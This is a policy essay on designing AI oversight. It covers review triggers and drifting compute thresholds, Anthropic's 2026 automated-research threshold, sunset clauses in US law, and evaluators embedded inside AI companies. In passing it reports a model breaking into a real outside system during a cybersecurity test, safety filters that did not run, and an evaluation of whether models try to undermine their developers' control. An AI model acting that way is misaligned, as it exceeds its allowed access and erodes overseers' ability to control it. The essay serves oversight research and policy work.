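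| Incident | Something has to go wrong first, and somebody has to discover it | Minor events that look serious | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident | Classify the event as minor |
| Request | Depends on how alert the named body is | Requests made for political or commercial reasons | The body lacks information or avoids conflict | Withhold information from the body |

A capability trigger most closely tracks what an overseer wants to know, but developers and evaluators are running out of tests that are hard enough. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic's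 best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

When measurements are noisy, overseers have to choose between false alarms and missed events. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the top of its confidence interval, 66 hours, was 5.5 times as high. If a rule calls for a review when the horizon reaches 24 hours, and measurements stay this uncertain, a trigger set at 24 hours would start the review late about half the time. To be nearly sure of starting on time, an overseer would have to set the trigger at 24/5.5, or about 4.4 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, models would pass that level more than ten months before they reach 24 hours.

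An incident can trigger a review only if someone notices it. Anthropic reported that one of its models broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in April 2026, and that the company did not notice for about three months. It began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A rule that one developer's incident triggers reviews at the others would have required the same check.

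Some failures surface only because a report is due. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from The Next Web, reports that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on a large set of contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. No incident could trigger a review while nobody knew about the gap. The public learned of it on 14 August from a scheduled Risk Report. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to list noteworthy cases where safeguards differed from those in the previous report.

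A body with the power to request a review might not use it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Compute triggers are the simplest to apply, and both the EU and the American states use them. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. To see how fast, write a model's effective compute as

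*E* = *C* × *A*

where *C* is the number of operations used in training and *A* is the efficiency of the training methods, set at 1 in the year the law passes. A legal threshold fixes *C*, but a model's abilities depend on *E*. If efficiency triples every year, then after *t* years a developer needs only *C*/3^*t* operations to match a model that once took *C*. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, would need 10²⁵ after about two years and one month.

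Developers also use more computation each year. If the largest training runs triple in size annually as well, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a threshold that at first caught only the largest run would, two years later, catch runs a ninth the size of the largest at that time.

These two changes call for opposite corrections:

| Purpose of the threshold | Correction | At the start | After two years |
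|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every model above a fixed level of ability | Divide by 3 each year | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Catch only the largest models of the day | Multiply by 3 each year | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, the two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of 81. A formula could apply either correction automatically, but legislators have to choose which one, and a law that doesn't say what its threshold is for leaves that choice open.

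In its June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It concedes that training dangerous models may come to require less computation, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense as a result. The proposal would apply only to developers that each year earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would at least cover companies with little revenue but very large research budgets, which the state laws miss.

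### The Anthropic threshold, July to November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a capability trigger that became relevant between two scheduled reports. The policy counts it as met in either of two cases, one of which is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

The second case is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster acceleration.

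The dates below come mainly from Zinner's comparison of Anthropic's successive filings for its share sale and from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The current version of the threshold takes effect |
| 15 July | Coverage date of the August Risk Report |
| 12 August | METR gets access to Anthropic's internal data |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report, which finds the threshold unmet |
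| 26 October | The share prospectus warns that Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus adds that this has happened before, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report's section on automated research |
| 9 November | The system card for Mythos 5.2 puts that model below the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain |
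| 10 November | A second amendment announces that Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but said it had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

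METR reviewed the private version and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

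Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell a speed-up of 1.97x from one of 2x. Most of the METR team put Anthropic's speed-up at about 2x in October but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a figure of 1.5x or more. Even with full access to the data, a reviewer could not have identified the month when the speed-up reached 2x.

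A different measure would have moved the date much further. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how that can be consistent with capabilities improving only twice as fast. Capabilities depend on both training methods and training computation, so if computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast.

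Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computation), so doubling it with the same computation takes four times the labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour. A trigger set at a doubling of staff productivity would therefore have fired long before one set at a doubling of progress. Anthropic's policy warns against confusing productivity with progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

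### What the 118 days show

The August report's finding was about models in use by 15 July, 118 days before the filing of 10 November. Anthropic based the November determination on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so both statements could be correct. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic spent 118 days above its threshold without telling anyone. It also doesn't measure how long Anthropic took to react, because the date on which its staff first expected a doubling is not public.

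A scheduled finding lasted less than four months under a policy that allows six months between reports. At the 131-day doubling rate, the time horizon would have grown 1.9-fold while the finding stood. The next Risk Report was not due until 14 February 2027, 96 days after the filing.

The news came out in a prospectus, which is governed by securities law. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which probably explains why Anthropic went through three versions of the same paragraph in 15 days. Its safety policy gave it less reason to hurry. The policy calls for an extra risk analysis when a particular model is released publicly or used inside the company, and a finding about future models and the overall pace of progress fits neither case. The finding also doesn't clearly require an outside review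 of the next report, because that duty applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it will publish more.

Outside reviews didn't fill the gap either, because they took two to three months. METR's (2026) *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took 83 days and came out on 8 May. It found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's announcement superseded the review five days later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* 67 days after the August report, although they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. Anthropic asks reviewers under its policy to comment within 30 days.

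### Capital triggers in American banking

American bank supervisors have used dates and triggers together since the early 1990s, including during a financial crisis. In the 1980s, regulators often let failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action. It requires regulators to act as a bank's capital, the funding that absorbs losses before depositors do, falls through set levels.

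The table gives the tiers that applied in 2007 but omits one of the ratios. A bank falls into a lower tier if either ratio is too low.

| Tier | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
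| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as making it sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used for this tier | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must normally close it or take control within 90 days |

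In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, examined how the system had worked since 2007. More than 300 banks had failed in that time, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion. The triggers had fired at many of them, but too late to prevent losses. Every bank that went through the process and then failed cost the fund money, and the losses were about the same share of assets as at banks that failed without going through it.

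Capital is a late sign of trouble, because a bank may not record a loss until well after the loan has gone bad. GAO found that other measures, such as the quality of a bank's loans and its concentration in particular sectors, also helped to predict failure. Examiners had often seen signs of trouble earlier, but regulators were inconsistent about whether and when they took formal action. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. Regulators and others told GAO that the existing system still helped, because it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

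The triggers can also miss a failure completely. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until it collapsed in March 2023, because its official capital ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds.

Mandatory action stopped regulators from ignoring problems, but it still relied on a measure that revealed them late. Anthropic has a similar difficulty. It warns in its filing that much of its evidence on acceleration comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score rises only after the research behind it is finished. Counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one is a sensible response. However, outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a test score, and METR's published assessment leaves out Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

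### Proposals for triggers in law

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany urges legislators to pass laws now that change automatically as AI develops, using three devices. A trigger would switch on a rule at a set point, such as a ban on training models with data about human psychological weaknesses once the models reach a certain benchmark. A sliding scale would tighten a rule gradually, for example by restricting who can use medical research models as they become more powerful. A decision tree would prepare different responses to different outcomes. For example, unemployed workers would get extra benefits if AI caused job losses, while the government could cut subsidies to companies if AI created jobs.

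Skladany expects three benefits. Society could act before a problem became hard to stop, legislators would have to think through several futures, and developers would know beforehand what each advance would lead to. The third is a good reply to the worry about legal certainty, if developers can tell how close they are to the trigger.

Frontier developers already make conditional promises called if-then commitments. For instance, a developer promises safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting a model's help to build a weapon of mass destruction if the model could guide a novice through it. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave companies to decide what is safe enough. The objection about penalties is weaker now that the state laws let authorities fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The other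 two still apply because the companies write the conditions themselves.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, by Schrepel, focuses more on who can start a review. It calls the Commission's monopoly on starting revisions a "single point of failure". Schrepel would give formal powers to national authorities that see local harm, technical bodies that detect a jump in capabilities, and civil society groups that document bias. They could act only when predetermined thresholds were met, which should keep out some frivolous requests.

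Having more bodies watch for events would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of three bodies has a 60% chance of noticing an important change. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If each also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 27%. The gain in detection is much smaller when all three depend on what the developer tells them, because they will tend to miss the same things.

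### Error and legitimacy

An automatic trigger can measure the right thing and still go wrong because its drafters did not foresee the circumstances. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment is both high and well above its level in the two previous years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as rising, so states stood to lose the extra weeks while millions of people were still out of work. Congress had to step in, and in December 2010 it let states compare current unemployment with a third previous year.

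A trigger also gives power to whoever maintains the measurement. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%. If a law had imposed new duties at a certain time horizon, that revision could have brought them into force although no model had changed. METR is an unelected private non-profit. American courts have long allowed Congress to make a rule depend on a fact that an official determines. In 1892, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that depended on a finding by the President. Leaving such a finding to a private body would be harder to defend. An agency could instead confirm each finding before it had legal effect, though this would cause some delay.

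Legislators may also be unwilling to give up control, as they were when they removed the conditional start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Skladany replies that legislators can always amend an automatic law. But the law is automatic because legislators act slowly, so a badly chosen trigger could do harm for a long time before they corrected it.

Most of these objections concern triggers that change a rule directly. If a trigger only starts a review, a false alarm wastes some staff time, and officials accountable for the result still decide what to do. The drawback is that those officials can look at the evidence and do nothing, a problem Congress tried to remove in 1991.

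### A latest date, with triggers that can only bring it forward

The two kinds of review work best together, with a calendar setting the latest date and triggers able only to bring it forward. The rules could be:

1. A full review starts no later than six months after the last one.
2. Any one of several triggers starts a review earlier, and no trigger can postpone one.
3. A triggered review may cover only the matter that set it off. In that case the date of the next full review stays the same, so a company can't use a narrow review to put off a broad one.
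4. At least one body outside the company can declare that a trigger has fired, and it has access to the evidence that it needs to do so.
5. Within 30 days, the overseer publishes a decision to change the rules or keep them, with reasons.

Let *p* be the share of important changes that the triggers catch, *s* the time from a change to the start of a triggered review, and *I* the interval between scheduled reviews. The average wait for a review is then roughly

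*ps* + (1 − *p*)*I*/2

If scheduled reviews happen every six months, and triggers catch half of all changes and start a review one month after each of those, the average wait between a change and its review is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 months. With the calendar alone, it would be three months. Reviewing every four months without triggers would also cut the wait to two months, but would take three full reviews a year instead of two. Triggers are therefore the lighter option if they add less work than one full review a year. If they catch nothing, the calendar still keeps the average wait to three months, whereas an overseer with triggers alone would never review the changes they missed.

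American bank supervision roughly combines scheduled reviews with event triggers. Banks report their finances every quarter, examiners visit every 12 to 18 months, and regulators act between visits when a bank's capital falls. Anthropic's policy comes close to this, with Risk Reports at least every six months and extra analyses for some models. But meeting the policy's research threshold does not trigger a report, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold.

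The table applies different starting points to the 2026 case. The warning level of 1.5 is invented.

| What starts the review | Date | Compared with the filing of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| A warning level of 1.5, applied to the private August report | By 14 August 2026 | 88 days earlier |
| The same level, applied to public system cards | Late September | About six weeks earlier |
| Anthropic's statement that it may imminently meet the threshold | 2 November | 8 days earlier |
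| METR's finding that a crossing was plausible | 5 November | 5 days earlier |
| A three-month calendar | 14 November | 4 days later |
| A six-month calendar | 14 February 2027 | 96 days later |

A quarterly calendar would have done almost as well as the filing, without relying on anyone to notice an event. Only the early warning level would have done much better, and a good level is easy to choose in hindsight. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the speed-up of late 2025, so a level of 1.5 might have triggered a review months earlier for the wrong reason. Under the combined design, that mistake would have led to one narrow review.

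The 88 days also depend on someone outside Anthropic being able to act on the private figures. METR had access from 12 August but had no authority to call for anything. The trust could request an outside review of the report, but not a decision by a fixed date. If either had been able to declare that a trigger had fired, it could have started a follow-up review as soon as the report was finished.

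An earlier review might not have changed Anthropic's safeguards, since METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. It would have been more useful for checking Anthropic's preparations for the threshold. The company plans to have certain measures in place when it reaches that point, including ambitious security research projects and logs of all critical AI development work. A review that began in August could have established which measures were ready and set dates for the rest before Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold.

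## Should oversight bodies and rules expire?

Officials who read a review can leave the rule as it is, whatever prompted the review. With an expiry date, the rule lapses if they do nothing, and how useful that is depends on what remains afterwards.

| What expires | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| A rule, such as a duty to publish a safety framework | The duty ends, unless another law imposes it | Companies that had to comply |
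| A body, such as a testing centre | Its rules may stay in force, but nobody receives the reports or checks compliance | Companies it oversaw |
| A ban on other rules, such as a federal law that blocks state AI laws | States can legislate again, and the laws they kept on the books probably become enforceable | Supporters of state regulation |

An expiry date puts the pressure to act on whoever would lose from the lapse. When a safety rule is about to expire, its supporters have to find a majority to renew it, while companies that dislike it need only wait. Companies that wanted a ban on state laws likewise have to find a majority to extend it before it expires.

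### Does expiry lead to a real review?

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 ends most committees of outside experts after two years unless the agency they advise renews their charter. Agencies usually do, and about 1,000 committees exist at any time. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lasted for decades through such renewals. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to close a third of the committees that no statute required, and President Trump gave a similar order in 2019. Both presidents evidently thought that the renewal process was not eliminating committees that were no longer useful. The likely reason is that the agency that decides on renewal also set up the committee.

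State sunset laws give the decision to legislators instead. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976. These laws list state agencies, often licensing boards for trades such as barbering, and give each an end date. Before that date, staff assess the agency, a committee holds hearings, and the legislature votes on whether to keep it. Within about five years, 36 states had a sunset law. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, the regulated trades lobbied hard, and few large agencies closed.

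Texas kept its law and has had more success. Since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 more elsewhere, and many of the agencies it kept had to change how they worked. But Texas has a permanent commission with its own staff, which normally reviews each agency only once every 12 years.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test, because the power is valuable to the government and controversial with the public. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date in 2012, and renewed it in December 2012, January 2018 and April 2024. Before the second and third renewals, Congress ran out of time and passed short extensions.

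The first renewal changed almost nothing except the expiry date. The second added a warrant requirement so narrow that it hardly ever applied. The third restricted the FBI's searches more seriously, after a court opinion released in 2023 revealed some 278,000 improper searches. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The third renewal also widened the range of companies that could be made to help with the surveillance, so forcing Congress to reconsider a power does not guarantee that Congress will narrow it.

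Expiry had more effect on a related power, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. By then Edward Snowden had revealed the programme and an appeals court had ruled it unlawful. The expiry date gave critics a vote when they already had the evidence and enough legislators were willing to risk a lapse.

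Such evidence is often missing. In a 2018 study of temporary laws in Israel, the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov found that few came with any arrangement for gathering information on how they had worked. McCray and colleagues made such an arrangement a condition of planned adaptation.

Reviews can also lead to changes without the threat of expiry. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier compares two periods of American practice. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies up to 2014 found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90% of the time. Frazier infers that legislators may well get statutes wrong too. The 90% figure is weak support for this, because agencies could often choose which rules to review, and clarifying a rule does not mean it was mistaken.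 But if the same kind of review can lead to so much more change under a different administration, an expiry date may matter less than whether the people in charge want to use the results. I know of no study that compares similar rules with and without expiry dates, which would be needed to settle this.

### Three years for a federal AI law

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bipartisan draft that would put much of American AI oversight on a three-year timetable. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released it for comment on 4 June (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to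 Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), which the House sent to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Four main parts of the June draft end three years after enactment:

- the section that gives the federal AI testing centre a statutory basis, with $100 million a year
- the duties on developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents
- the system of licensed outside auditors
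- preemption, meaning the ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development

Whistleblower protection has no end date, but it covers only people who report violations of federal law. After three years, the draft's main duties on frontier developers would no longer be federal law, so the protection would cover much less.

Trahan's office explains the limit on preemption as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged" with changes in technology and case law (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). But look at what Congress would know when it had to decide. Suppose the draft became law on 1 January 2027 and everyone used the full time allowed:

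| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Preemption begins |
| 2 March 2027 | The Commerce Department sets up the centre |
| 2 June 2027 | The centre gets a director |
| 30 June 2027 | The system for reporting incidents opens |
| 1 January 2028 | Developers publish frameworks and hire auditors; the centre sends Congress its first report |
| 1 January 2029 | Second report |
| 1 January 2030 | Third report; all four parts end |

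The first report would be due on the same day as the first frameworks, and the third on the day the law expired. Only the second would arrive before the law expired and draw on experience with the main duties, and it would have only a year of that experience. The EU had the same problem when it reviewed its AI Act before most of the Act applied.

There could also be a gap at the start, because preemption takes effect immediately while developers have a year to publish their frameworks. If courts decided that preemption covered the laws in California, New York and Illinois, nobody could require a framework for up to a year. The scope of preemption is unclear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent.

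The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually wants less regulation, considers the three-year limit perhaps the greatest concern about the draft. It objects that Congress would build a complex system and then expose it to "volatile political winds". This objection suggests that predictability matters to critics of AI rules as well as to their supporters.

Bullock, who wants stronger federal oversight, argues that the government needs to start building technical expertise now because it can't do so in days or months. The time this takes is also my main worry about the limit. The licensing system needs regulations, applicants and trained examiners before the first audit. A specialist who joined the centre at the end of its first year would have two years of guaranteed work, and might well spend part of the second looking for another job.

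The centre wouldn't have to close in 2030, since the Commerce Department already runs it without a statute. But it would lose its licensing power and its special authority to pay experts more.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Bullock describes the ban as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". Two senators agreed on a five-year version at the end of June, but the deal collapsed almost immediately, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

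Halving the term did not save the proposal. An expiry date makes a law easier to accept when opponents can tolerate it until it expires, and many opponents didn't want to go five years with neither state nor federal rules. The 2026 draft shortens the ban and adds federal duties in exchange for it.

The number of times the time horizon would double in each period depends on which of the earlier estimates one uses:

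| Period | Every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (advisory committee charter) | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 3 years (draft Act) | 5.1 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| 5 years (shortened moratorium) | 8.6 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| 10 years (original moratorium) | 17.1 | 27.9 | 41.0 |

At the middle rate, a horizon of five hours and twenty minutes would grow to about 44 working weeks in three years. Extrapolating to ten years gives more than 600,000 working years. A legislator voting in 2025 did not know what kind of system the states would be forbidden to regulate in 2035.

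The draft uses the same time period for correcting a compute threshold and building an institution, but even three years is far too long to wait before correcting a threshold and rather short for building an institution.

### Bodies that changed without reaching an expiry date

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021, investigated major computer break-ins much as air accident investigators examine crashes. In its best-known report, in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The board had two-year terms that the department could extend, but the dismissals came in the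 middle of one.

The US AI Safety Institute survived under a different name. The government set it up in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a reaction that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

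The second renaming followed an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The body is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the sentence describing its role is nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its funding constrains it more than its name does. In June, Trahan's office put that funding at $15 million a year, while Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts it at about $10 million.

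Neither body had a statute of its own, so officials could dismiss or reshape it without a vote in Congress. Three guaranteed years would be an improvement for such a body. The Cato Institute's objection is strongest when the alternative is a permanent statute, but is weaker when the alternative is an executive order that the next president can cancel.

### What a missed renewal costs

Supporters of expiry dates argue that old rules otherwise pile up. Frazier's example is an American rule that makes drivers put warning triangles on the road behind a stopped lorry. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, and regulators have yet to approve warning lights as a substitute. An expiry date would at least have forced somebody to review the rule.

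An expiry date might also remove a rule that almost everyone wants to keep. In July 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's power to inspect security against terrorism at high-risk chemical plants expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and two years later it was still suspended. A law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. The 2026 draft would extend that law to 2035 but give its own AI provisions three years, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

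Politicians can also block a renewal bill to get something unrelated. In 2017 Texas legislators failed to renew five licensing boards, including the one that licenses doctors, because the lieutenant governor held up the renewal to force a special session on other bills. The governor called the session, and legislators then renewed the boards. A bill to renew AI oversight would attract the same tactics, and each renewal would give companies another chance to lobby against every duty.

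Frequent expiry makes these problems worse. Suppose Congress renews a law on time nine times out of ten. With a three-year term, the chance that the law gets through 15 years without a lapse is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a one-year term, it is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. Yearly renewals might become more routine and so more reliable, but routine renewal also made the advisory committee charters a weak test. A law with a term short enough to keep up with AI would therefore either lapse fairly often or be renewed without much thought.

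### Middle options

One way to avoid gaps is default extension, under which a rule continues unless somebody votes to end it. The European Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act renews itself this way. But default extension removes most of the threat of expiry and leaves little more than a review date. A single six-month extension would keep some of that threat. At one doubling every 131 days, it would add 1.4 doublings to the age of the rule, which seems a small drawback compared with having no rule. Texas does something similar by giving an abolished agency a year to wind down.

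Staggered expiry dates would stop one legislative deadlock from ending every provision at once. But if the duties on developers expired a year before the preemption of state law, companies would spend that year free of both federal and state rules. Preemption should therefore end no later than the duties. The testing centre should last longest, because its staff hold the evidence that legislators need to judge the other provisions.

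A third option is to let a rule expire only after an independent body has published a review of it. This directly addresses the lack of evidence, but anyone who wants to keep the rule can delay the review. The reviewer may also become unable to work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a long report on Section 702 seven months before the 2024 renewal. In January 2025, 15 months before the next expiry date, the President dismissed three of the board's members and left it without a quorum. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would be a safer choice because the President can't dismiss its head. Frazier suggests that university AI law centres could also do evaluations. With either reviewer, the law would still need a final expiry date in case no review appeared.

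It may be better to put short expiry dates on smaller things, such as audit findings and auditors' licences, than on whole laws. The 2026 draft already does this in its audit section, though it doesn't call it expiry. An auditor who decides that an earlier finding about a developer no longer holds must report this within seven days, and the developer then has seven days to respond. The centre must revoke an auditor's licence if technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. Neither step requires a vote in Congress or leaves developers without any duties.

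Compute thresholds could work similarly if the law specified what happens when nobody updates them. Kornbluh proposes default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, like those Congress set for hazardous waste in 1984. If the EPA failed to set treatment standards in time, companies could no longer dispose of the waste on land. The EPA met the main deadlines, although it has often been late with its air quality reviews.

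An AI law might make the 10²⁶ threshold expire every year and fall to 10²⁵ unless the centre confirmed or replaced it. Developers between the two figures would then have a strong reason to press for a review on time, whereas under an ordinary sunset they would have nothing to lose by waiting. But if officials were late anyway, those developers would take on new duties through no fault of their own, so the default has to be tolerable for a few months.

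## Should oversight speed up or development slow down?

Review clauses and expiry dates help only if overseers finish their work before models reach the next dangerous level. Marchant gives two ways to close the gap between oversight and development. Overseers can shorten the review interval and the response lag, or developers can lengthen the doubling time.

Suppose the best model is a factor of four short of that level and the time horizon doubles every 131 days. Models would then reach the level in 262 days. An overseer that reviews every 91 days and takes 300 more to change a rule can finish 129 days too late. To close that gap through faster oversight alone, the overseer would have to cut the 300-day lag to 171 days. If only development slowed, the doubling time would have to rise to 196 days, METR's average since 2019. Cutting the lag by two months and slowing the doubling time to 166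 days would also be enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can measure faster if they work inside a company, because they don't have to wait for its reports. METR began work on Anthropic's internal data in August 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, as it could with METR's earlier review of the August Risk Report.

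OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and from two evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
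| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

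OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and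 the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilots don't keep Altman's promise.

A more serious limit of the agreement is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but regulators and the public won't.

Embedding has not yet made published reviews faster. METR published its assessment of research acceleration 85 days after gaining access to Anthropic's data, while its earlier review of the February Risk Report took 83 days. But the research acceleration assessment went much deeper, and a team that already knows the company's systems may need less time for its next assessment.

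### Dependence and capacity

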